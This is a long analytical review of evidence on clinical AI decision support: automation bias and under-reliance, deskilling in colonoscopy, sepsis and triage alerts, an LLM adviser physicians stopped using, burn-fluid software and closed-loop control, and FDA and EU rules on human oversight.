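Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting correct advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers did when they disregarded at least 150 sound warnings. It leaves less evidence than automation bias, because a physician who ignores a good suggestion makes the same mistake as one who never received it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that some clinicians become reluctant to act on a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

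In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the same people. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

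In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. In another 48, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17. They rejected correct advice and accepted incorrect advice at almost the same rate, about 36% and 35%, but rejecting correct advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers. A warning that made physicians more sceptical of all of CORA's advice could therefore have lowered their accuracy.

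CORA's citations helped physicians in most cases and misled them in a few. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, but only 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if the citations seemed irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Looking for support was still sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others.

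*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one version of the display, participants followed correct advice more often than with another (77% against 68%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35% against 44%). The display changed how much they trusted the AI but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

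### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who stops practising a skill may lose the ability to judge independently whether a machine is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software in late 2021. After introducing it, the centres used the software for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

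The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

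Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how quickly the doctors worked.

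They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the fall at all four only if their rates were all unusually high in the first three months.

The results with the AI switched on also make loss of skill alone a less convincing explanation. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before, when they worked without it. A loss of skill could in principle outweigh the software's help, but a change in the patients or the pace of work would explain the figure at least as well.

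A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
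|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods, though some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less attentive while they expect its help, and the effect fades after they stop using it. Doctors in a hospital hit by a power cut or cyberattack would be in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because they would suddenly lose software they were still using regularly.

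### Training emergency and burn physicians

None of these colonoscopy studies included beginners. The Polish doctors were veterans, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A trainee who sees the software's answer to every case from the first day might never learn the skill that a veteran could lose. This could be the more serious risk, since experience gives some protection against automation bias.

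In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising a task less once software does it reliably is not necessarily harmful, but becomes unsafe if clinicians can no longer cope when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either on patients or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

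If DeepView detects deep burns that physicians miss, patients who arrive on days when trainees practise without it may get worse care. A burn unit could instead hide DeepView's map until the trainee has pressed the wound, watched the blood return and written down a depth. The patient would still benefit from the map, and the trainee could check both assessments against the wound three weeks later, unless a surgeon had grafted it.

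Emergency physicians get less of this feedback because their patients leave within hours and another department often makes the final diagnosis. To teach them when to overrule software, a hospital would have to send those diagnoses back to them. It could also use simulated cases with planted errors. The simulations should include plenty of cases where the software's advice is right, so that trainees don't learn to reject it every time.

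### Answering first and showing uncertainty

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before they see an LLM's answer. This preserves an independent opinion and makes any disagreement visible, but it doesn't ensure that clinicians will stick to a correct answer. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first but still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they answered before or after seeing its analysis, though that analysis contained no planted errors.

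The software should also answer without seeing the clinician's diagnoses, which it may otherwise repeat. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this influence as both helpful and harmful. When the clinician's and the software's answers differ, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second, uninvolved clinician. A large hospital could do this for dangerous conditions, but a small one may have only one physician on duty at night.

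Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and the average rating three other LLMs gave each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

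The result is promising because the signal varied from case to case and so showed physicians where to look. But the researchers added the errors by hand, and other LLMs may recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all four models missed the same disease, the light might be green, which could make physicians trust a wrong answer more, as a supportive-looking citation did.

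### Software that declines to answer

A program can also abstain, leaving the physician to diagnose the patient unaided. Current LLMs differ widely in how often they abstain when they should. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it cannot answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

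Suppose two models each diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 200, so it gives 118 wrong diagnoses and abstains 82 times. The second guesses on only 4%, so it gives 8 wrong diagnoses and abstains 192 times. A physician reviewing the diagnoses would find an error in about one of every eight from the first model and one of every hundred from the second. With the second model, the physician could spend the time saved on the 192 patients without a diagnosis.

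Real models would not share the same 80%, and a model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero, so a hospital would have to look at accuracy too. The test also covers facts rather than patients. A model may abstain on a question about an obscure fact and still diagnose the scalded woman confidently, because nothing in the notes shows that her hoarseness was left out. Hospitals would need to measure abstention on their own records, including incomplete ones.

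### Auditing samples of cases

An audit can show which errors a physician is unlikely to catch, though it can't help the patient being treated at the time. Amoei and colleagues propose collecting a clinician's unaided diagnosis and the software's diagnosis for the same cases, then checking both against an agreed answer. They illustrate this with an invented example of 1,000 cases.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
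|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician and the software are both wrong in 15 cases, so the clinician has grounds to correct at most 60 of the software's 75 errors. If the two failed independently, they would both be wrong in about 7 cases. A hospital that knew only that the software was 92.5% accurate would not know about this overlap. It would also miss the overlap if it audited only disagreements, since a clinician and a program can agree on the same wrong diagnosis.

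Measuring the overlap between clinicians' errors and a program's errors precisely takes far more cases than most departments could review. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that shared errors should not exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a program whose errors were independent would pass a 1,000-case audit only 3% of the time, and a 20,000-case audit 60% of the time. Small hospitals would have to pool their cases, although that could hide a problem specific to one of them. They would also have to repeat the audit after major software updates, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still make a larger share of its errors on the patients whom clinicians misjudge.

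## What happened when hospitals put these systems to work

Software in working hospitals has changed how clinicians treat patients, but there is only weak evidence that patients recover better. This is true of all four kinds of system described here: sepsis alerts, triage software, an LLM adviser called SHAKED, and programs that calculate fluids for severe burns. Clinicians decide whether to act on the output, so the results depend on their response as well as on the software. The main studies also did not assign patients to the software at random, so the patients who seemed to benefit may have differed from the rest in other ways.

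### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis becomes more dangerous the longer it goes untreated, but its early signs, such as a fast pulse and fast breathing, are common in other illnesses. Alert software recalculates each patient's risk from the vital signs, blood results and other entries in the electronic record. When the risk passes a threshold, the software warns a nurse or physician, who decides whether the patient has an infection and, if so, orders antibiotics.

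Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model that the company Epic supplied with its record system. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a threshold within the range Epic recommended (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
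| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still flagged 18% of all stays. About seven in eight alerts were false. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because clinicians were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one they might otherwise have treated late.

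A year later, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published much better results for their system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Clinicians who open a TREWS alert see the findings behind it and either confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

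Clinicians also paid attention to TREWS. In a companion paper, Henry and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The 38% is well above the 12% of Epic's alerts that were right in Michigan, although a clinician's confirmation is a looser standard than the formal criteria Wong and colleagues used.

The lower mortality is harder to interpret, because Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with those whose alerts were confirmed late or never, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Even an alert that helped no one could produce the same pattern. Suppose 500 flagged patients arrive when the hospital is quiet, and clinicians promptly confirm 80% of their alerts. Another 500 arrive when it is overcrowded, and clinicians promptly confirm 40%. Good staffing keeps mortality at 10% in the quiet periods, and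 crowding raises it to 20% in the others.

Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 80 (13.3%) die, compared with 70 (17.5%) of the other 400. Crowding accounts for the entire 4.2-point gap, which is larger than the one in the study.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but medical records contain little about how busy or attentive the staff were, or how obvious the infection looked at the bedside. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit. The study is good evidence that a well-designed alert can get clinicians' attention, but weaker evidence that it saved lives.

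Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how often the original model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model achieved 87% with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected serious infection. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected it.

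The closest later evidence from emergency departments concerns a different program, COMPOSER, which can withhold a prediction when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego, before and after staff began receiving its alerts. They estimated that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. The study compares all patients in one period with all patients in another, so it avoids the problem of comparing prompt responders with slow ones. But anything else that changed at about the same time could have contributed to the fall.

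Any such alert would be less reliable for the scalded woman from the earlier sections. A large burn alone can cause a fast pulse, fast breathing and abnormal blood results, so a program trained mainly on other patients could keep flagging an infection she doesn't have.

### AI advice at the triage desk

Triage software is used once, in the first minutes, whereas sepsis alerts can arrive at any point in a hospital stay. The software advises on urgency rather than diagnosis. It uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical history to estimate the chances of outcomes such as intensive care, an emergency procedure or admission, then suggests one of the five triage levels. The nurse sees the suggestion and assigns the level.

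*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., NEJM AI, 2025) compared more than 170,000 visits to three American emergency departments before and after the departments introduced an AI triage tool. Afterwards, the triage levels nurses assigned matched patients' later needs more closely, and patients moved through the departments faster.

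The sample is far larger than in any of the diagnostic experiments, and it includes patients whom the departments sent home. But the study still compares two periods, and waiting times also depend on staffing, free beds and the number of arrivals. The triage level may also affect the outcome used to check its accuracy. A patient whom the nurse puts in a higher level gets a bed, a monitor and a senior physician sooner, and may be more likely to go to intensive care partly for that reason. That would make the triage level look more accurate than it was.

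Nurses could choose a different level from the one the software suggested, and the tool's value depends on what happens when they disagree with it. If a nurse would have chosen the suggested level anyway, the software changes nothing. A nurse who overrides the suggestion may be ignoring a sound warning, or may have noticed something the software had no data on, such as a hoarse voice. The overall override rate can't distinguish between these cases, since a high rate could result from stubborn nurses or poor suggestions, and a low one from excellent software or nurses' tendency to defer to it (automation bias).

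Nurses could record their own triage level before they see the suggestion, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for diagnoses. This would help tell these apart, but triage nurses would have to do the extra step for every patient.

### SHAKED, an adviser that physicians stopped opening

Glauser (2025), in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, describes AI adoption so far as patchy, with individual doctors choosing their own approaches. One hospital has measured in detail what happens when a department introduces an LLM adviser for everyone.

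SHAKED combines several LLMs and gives advice when a physician opens it. For four weeks, physicians in one unit of a large emergency department could use it, while a parallel unit worked as usual. The two units treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the main results.

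SHAKED's advice made no difference to how long patients stayed, which was 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). Physicians' use of the software fell from 68% to 30%.

Yesil blames doctors' fatigue, and one result supports that. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28%. A physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. If fatigue is the cause, physicians consult the software least often when they are most likely to need a second opinion.

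Fatigue within a shift cannot easily explain why use fell over the four weeks, because physicians were presumably working similar shifts in the first week and the last. More likely, they tried the new tool, learned where it helped, and stopped using it elsewhere. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Besides being more tired, physicians near the end of a shift may be handing over patients whose diagnosis is already settled.

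Low use would have diluted any benefit. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes for each patient whose physician opened it, and physicians opened it for half their patients, the average saving across the unit would be 10 minutes. That would be easy to miss in an average stay of almost five hours, much of it spent waiting for scans, results and beds. The advice may therefore have helped the physicians who took it, but the study measured what the department gained from making it available, which is the result that should matter to a hospital buying the software.

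The safety results are encouraging but limited. One of the 100 sampled outputs was inappropriate, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Appropriate advice can also add nothing, for example when it recommends a scan the physician has already ordered.

Designers of such software have to choose whether its advice appears automatically or only when a physician clicks for it. Automatic advice reaches even tired physicians, but it adds to the warnings that they learn to dismiss. In the Kenyan clinics, where the LLM's warnings appeared automatically, officers ignored nearly a quarter of the most serious ones. Requiring a click avoids interruptions, but physicians may not read the advice. A hospital could combine the two by letting the software interrupt only when a dangerous condition is missing from the physician's notes, although those few interruptions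 would have to be accurate.

### Predicting the next hour of a burn

Burn units have used decision support for longer than emergency departments have used LLMs, and for the narrower task of managing fluid replacement. After a large burn, fluid leaks out of the blood vessels, even in parts of the body that are not burned. The patient can die without replacement fluid, but some of that fluid leaks too. Too much fluid can flood the lungs or cause compartment syndrome, in which swelling raises the pressure inside the abdomen, a limb or the eye socket enough to cut off blood flow.

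Formulas based on weight and burn size set only the starting fluid rate. *American Burn Association Clinical Practice Guidelines on Burn Shock Resuscitation* (Cartotto, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) now recommends starting from half the Parkland formula's amount, which for the scalded woman would be about 3.2 litres over the first day instead of 6.3. Staff then measure her urine every hour, because healthy output suggests enough blood is reaching the kidneys. They raise the rate if she produces too little urine and lower it if she produces too much.

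In practice, clinicians raise a burn patient's fluid rate more readily than they lower it. *Burn Resuscitation* (Endorf and Dries, 2011) describes a study in which clinicians were significantly less likely to cut fluids when urine output was high than to add fluids when it was low. *Closed-Loop and Decision-Assist Resuscitation of Burn Patients* (Salinas, Drew and colleagues, 2008) pooled 31 studies with 1,498 patients and found that 86% of the studies reported average volumes above the Parkland formula's estimate, a tendency burn doctors call fluid creep.

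To counter it, US Army burn researchers developed a program that a company later sold as Burn Navigator. Salinas, Chung and colleagues describe the original method in *Computerized decision support system improves fluid resuscitation following severe burns* (2011). They recorded the hourly fluid rates and urine output of 39 patients with burns over more than 20% of the body. The fluid rate started high and fell along a curve, while urine output followed a straight line, so the amount of fluid needed to produce each millilitre of urine changed from hour to hour. The program learned that relationship and uses it in four steps.

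1. It sets a starting rate of 10 millilitres per hour for each percent of the body burned, with more for patients over 80 kilograms. The scalded woman would start at 225 millilitres per hour.

2. Each hour, it fits a straight line through the last three urine readings and extends the line to predict the next one. If her readings were 55, 45 and 35 millilitres, the prediction would be 25. The last reading is still inside the target range of 30 to 50, but the program would already recommend more fluid.

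3. It calculates how much to change the previous hour's rate to bring her urine output to 40 millilitres, given the hours since the burn, her weight and the burn's size.

4. It shrinks the change when the prediction is close to the target, multiplying it by 1 − *e*^(−(*U* − 40)²/25), where *U* is the predicted urine output and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. At a prediction of 42 millilitres, only about 15% of the change remains, while at 50 nearly all of it does. This stops the program from adjusting the pump over trivial differences.

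Prediction matters because an hourly reading is out of date almost as soon as a nurse takes it. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) explain in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* that using the predicted reading helps the program anticipate changes in the patient's condition.

The staff do everything else. In the original version, a nurse typed in the urine reading, checked the recommended rate and set the pump. Anyone who rejected a recommendation had to enter a reason. The program also warned staff when the total fluid given over 24 hours reached 200 millilitres per kilogram, or 14 litres for the scalded woman.

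*Nursing Documentation Variability Among Burn Centers Using the Burn Navigator* (Coates, Rizzo and colleagues, 2022) describes the burden on nurses of recording the same data in both Burn Navigator and the patient's record while caring for critically ill people. The two sets of entries agreed well on average, but the recorded time of injury was identical for only 26 of 296 patients. Belmont's *Burn Navigator* page now lists an optional link that fills in the record automatically.

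### The closed loop that worked in sheep

The same calculation could control the pump directly. Avital and colleagues point out that advisory and closed-loop systems can use almost identical algorithms.

Engineers built a closed-loop controller for burn fluids as early as 1981, but they ran out of funding. A later version used a digital urine monitor, a computer and an infusion pump. As Salinas and colleagues describe it, the controller finds the error, *E*, by subtracting the measured urine output from the target. It then calculates:

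new rate = previous rate × (1 + *K*₁ × *E* + *K*₂ × the accumulated total of past errors)

The constant *K*₁ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current shortfall, and *K*₂ sets how strongly it reacts to one that has persisted. If urine output is too low, the error is positive and the controller increases the fluid rate. It can repeat this every minute, which is useful because urine output often responds to a change in fluids within 5 to 10 minutes.

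The researchers tested the closed-loop controller for 48 hours on 10 sheep with burns over 40% of the body. Technicians adjusted the fluids by hand for another 11 sheep, following a strict table of rules. Average urine output was nearly the same in both groups, but it varied less from hour to hour under closed-loop control. The closed-loop sheep also received 10% to 15% less fluid, though this difference was not statistically significant. The controller might have had a larger advantage over ordinary hospital practice than over technicians who had a rule for every reading.

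The US Army team later built a prototype of a closed-loop Burn Navigator for research and animal testing. According to Avital and colleagues, its pump lacked FDA clearance and nobody has commercialised the system. The published explanations are more about approval and acceptance than poor control. Salinas and colleagues expected full FDA approval to take several years and proposed an advisory version that hospitals could use sooner. Romanowski and Palmieri (2017) add in *Pediatric burn resuscitation* that most physicians are uncomfortable with a completely closed loop.

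Their discomfort has a practical basis. The monitor reads zero urine whether the catheter is blocked or the patient's circulation is failing. If the controller acted on a false zero, it would keep increasing fluids for a patient who might already have too much. The researchers' system therefore sounds an alarm after 10 minutes without urine so that a nurse can check the tube. The monitor also gave false readings when it was not level or when someone shook the collection canister. A person at the bedside can easily recognise each of these faults, but the designers have to anticipate them all.

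Supporters of automation can reply that nurses also misread monitors, and that a closed loop would help most where no burn expert can supervise the fluids, such as on a battlefield or after an explosion with many casualties. But a clinician still had to set the target for all ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed.

*Protocolized resuscitation of burn patients* (2016) credits advisory systems with a different advantage, helping staff spot trends and discuss the patient. A closed-loop system would save labour, but it might give the team fewer reasons to check on the patient.

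### What happened to patients with burns

In the first clinical test of the advisory program, Salinas and colleagues compared 32 patients treated with it from November 2007 to January 2009 with 38 patients from the previous three years.

| | Before the program (38) | With the program (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fluid over 48 hours | 26.3 litres | 15.6 litres |
| Fluid given before reaching hospital | 5.0 litres | 3.2 litres |
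| Time with urine output on target | 23% | 31% |
| Deaths | 44% | 29% |

The saving of more than 10 litres is striking, but the second row shows that patients in the later group had also received a third less fluid before they reached the hospital, when the program could not have affected their treatment. Doctors and ambulance crews were becoming more aware of fluid creep in those years, so fluid volumes in the burn unit might have fallen somewhat even without the program.

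The choice of patients may also have made the program look better than it was. The unit used it on 66 patients in that period, but the researchers analysed only those with at least 24 hours of recommendations, excluding any who stopped sooner because of complications, death or other reasons. They required comparison patients from the earlier period to have survived 24 hours and received fluids throughout, which removes some of the bias. But a patient who came off the program within 24 hours because of a complication would be excluded, while a similar patient from the earlier period could be included if the fluids continued.

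Salinas and colleagues describe the fall in deaths as significant, but by a simple calculation from their percentages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Their results also show no difference in time in intensive care, but their conclusion lists an improvement, which Romanowski and Palmieri repeat in their review. Several of the study's researchers had applied for a patent on the system.

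Urine output was on target more often in hours when clinicians kept the actual rate within 100 millilitres of the program's recommendation. This finding has the same weakness as the TREWS result. According to Endorf and Dries, clinicians followed 83.2% of the recommendations and rejected others when the change seemed too large or too small or when the patient's blood pressure was low. They were therefore more likely to depart from the program when a patient was unstable, and such a patient's urine output would be hard to control whether or not they followed it.

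A larger study, *The Battle of the Titans* (Rizzo, Coates and colleagues, 2022), followed 300 adults at five American burn centres and analysed 285 of them. All five centres used Burn Navigator, and there was no comparison group without it. In the first 24 hours, patients received a median of 3.7 millilitres of the main fluid per kilogram of body weight for each percent of the body burned, close to the Parkland formula's 4. The researchers conclude that the program appeared to standardise treatment across the centres. But individual amounts ranged from 1.3 to 12.3 millilitres, and without earlier figures from the same centres, nobody can tell whether their practice had become more alike.

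*Initial Results of the American Burn Association (ABA) Observational Multi-Center Evaluation* compares patients in the study whose staff followed the program with those whose staff did not. Staff counted as following it if they kept the hourly fluid rate within 20 millilitres of the recommendation at least 83% of the time. Burn shock, in which too little blood reaches the organs, was less common among patients whose staff followed the program. However, shock could be a cause of staff departing from the recommendations as well as a result.

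The complications in this study raise a more basic doubt about the program's urine output target. Rizzo, Coates and colleagues (2022), in *Examination of Burn Resuscitation Complications from the Burn Navigator Observational Trial*, counted 156 complications in 92 patients. Among the patients with acute kidney injury, 59% had averaged more than 30 millilitres of urine an hour over the first day, the lower limit of the target range. Another 17 patients had both a compartment syndrome, usually a sign of too much fluid, and shock or kidney injury, which the researchers attributed to too little. A closed-loop system that kept urine output on target every minute might not have protected these patients. Clinicians who also watch blood pressure, blood tests and the tightness of the abdomen have information that urine output, the program's main input, does not provide.

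Urine output is hard to keep in the target range even when staff follow the software's advice. The Arizona Burn Center built its own program, BIRDS, into its electronic records in 2023. Richerbach, Islas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Novel Decision Support System (BIRDS)*, report that staff followed 87% of its hourly recommendations in 66 patients, far steadier use than with SHAKED. Compared with the centre's earlier patients, fluid treatment ended after 23 hours instead of 31, and excessive urine output fell by more than half. Yet urine output was in the target range in only 20% of hours.

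Burn staff may have kept using BIRDS because it helped them choose a fluid rate, which they had to do every hour for a major burn, and it worked inside the record they already had open. Physicians, by contrast, could complete a shift without using SHAKED.

### When a correlation of 0.93 is not enough

Specialised software costs money, and many hospitals that receive burned patients do not have it. In *Utilizing AI Decision Support Tools in Burn Resuscitation*, Tejiram, Hage and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a general-purpose LLM could replace it. They gave GPT-5 the same information, including hourly urine output, that Burn Navigator had received for 18 patients at a Washington burn centre, and compared 387 recommended fluid rates.

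The average recommended rates were close, at 462 millilitres per hour for GPT-5 and 450 for Burn Navigator. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates fell exactly on a straight line. But a high correlation does not mean that the rates were the same. If GPT-5 had always recommended twice Burn Navigator's rate, the correlation would have been 1.

The limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two methods, are a better measure. Tejiram and colleagues give limits of −400 to 600 millilitres per hour, so GPT-5 could recommend 400 millilitres less or 600 more than Burn Navigator for the same patient in the same hour. An extra 600 millilitres an hour would total 1.8 litres in three hours.

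The limits of −400 and 600 millilitres do not fit their other figures. They also report that about 95% of the differences were within 200 millilitres of the average difference, which was 12.3. Standard limits of agreement are centred on the average difference, but these are centred on 100. The range they give as the confidence interval for the average difference, −222 to 246, is centred on 12 and looks much more like the true limits of agreement. A confidence interval for the average should be far narrower with 387 comparisons.

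Even if the narrower range is correct, a difference of 246 millilitres an hour is too large to ignore. It is more than half the average rate and more than the scalded woman's starting rate of 225. The largest disagreements came at rates between 500 and 1,000 millilitres an hour, which patients with the most extensive burns are likely to need.

The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because GPT-5's mistakes could not build up. It received urine readings from patients whose fluids Burn Navigator had guided, so if it recommended far too much fluid at hour three, the reading at hour four did not change. But a disagreement is not always GPT-5's error. Burn Navigator was the standard because it was the established tool, not because its rates had proved best for these patients, so the comparison cannot show which rate would have done less harm.

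### Designs that could show a benefit

Researchers can test hospital software properly without assigning each patient separately. Arabi and colleagues tested a sepsis alert this way in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched the alert on in a random order until all of them had it. The researchers could therefore compare wards that had the alert with wards still waiting for it, and separate its effect from general improvements in care. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert.

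That alert used a rule rather than AI. The rule was based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and a nurse could check it by hand. The trial is strong evidence that prompting staff to think of sepsis can save lives on a ward. It doesn't show that a more complex prediction would save more lives, or that the same prompt would help in an emergency department, where physicians are already looking for dangerous illness.

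A hospital could test SHAKED in a similar way by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts. The researchers would have to count every patient on those shifts, including those whose physicians never opened it. Counting only the patients whose physicians used it would repeat the TREWS problem, because physicians choose when to ask for help. The researchers would also need to measure outcomes more closely tied to the purpose of the advice than length of stay is, such as missed diagnoses and unplanned returns to hospital.

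For burn fluids, the main obstacle to measuring an effect on survival is the number of patients needed. A trial that assigned patients individually would need about 900 in each group, six times as many as the five burn centres enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15%. Cartotto and colleagues left survival out of their guideline's formal questions because the existing studies were too small and too weak. They make only a weak recommendation that clinicians consider using decision support to reduce fluid volumes.

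Researchers could study fewer patients if they counted compartment syndrome and kidney injury as well as deaths. They would first have to agree on definitions of both conditions, because each of the five centres in the Burn Navigator study used its own.

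## Who answers for the diagnosis, and what the law allows

American regulators let DeepView's maker sell it as an aid to physicians, but not as a device that diagnoses burns by itself. Starting in December 2027, the European Union will require human oversight of most diagnostic and triage software, but it will not require a clinician to check every result. Neither set of rules settles who should compensate a patient when a clinician and a program both miss a deep burn.

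### What the DeepView order requires

The FDA authorised DeepView on 21 May 2026 through its De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. A De Novo order lets one company sell one product, but it also creates a class of device and sets conditions for every later product in that class.

The FDA calls this class a "software-aided adjunctive diagnostic device", where "adjunctive" means that the device adds to a clinician's own assessment. The label must state that the device is not for stand-alone diagnosis or for confirming a clinical diagnosis, although a surgeon who examines a burn and then looks at the map is doing something very close to confirming one.

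Makers must prove that users assess wounds more accurately with the device than without it, in the intended patients and under realistic conditions. Makers must also report how accurate the device is alone, including for relevant groups of patients. The order sets no minimum for stand-alone accuracy, but makers must justify their results clinically.

Two invented devices show what this condition rewards.

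| | Surgeons alone | Device alone | Surgeons with device | Do users improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 70% | 95% | 70% | No |
| Device B | 70% | 80% | 75% | Yes |

Device A is far more accurate than the surgeons, but it fails the condition because they ignore it. Device B passes even though the surgeons using it do worse than the device alone. The condition therefore requires augmentation (surgeons do better with the device than without it) but not complementarity (they also do better than the device alone).

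It also makes partnership with a clinician part of the device class. The maker of a later product normally has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which includes having the same intended use. A camera intended to diagnose burns without a clinician would have a different intended use, so its maker could not rely on DeepView as a precedent, however similar the hardware.

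### What full automation would need instead

The maker of an autonomous burn device would probably have to apply for a new device class, as the maker of the diabetic eye system did, or seek premarket approval, the stricter route for the highest-risk devices. Because the device would not be helping a user decide, the maker would have to show that the device's own decisions are safe to act on.

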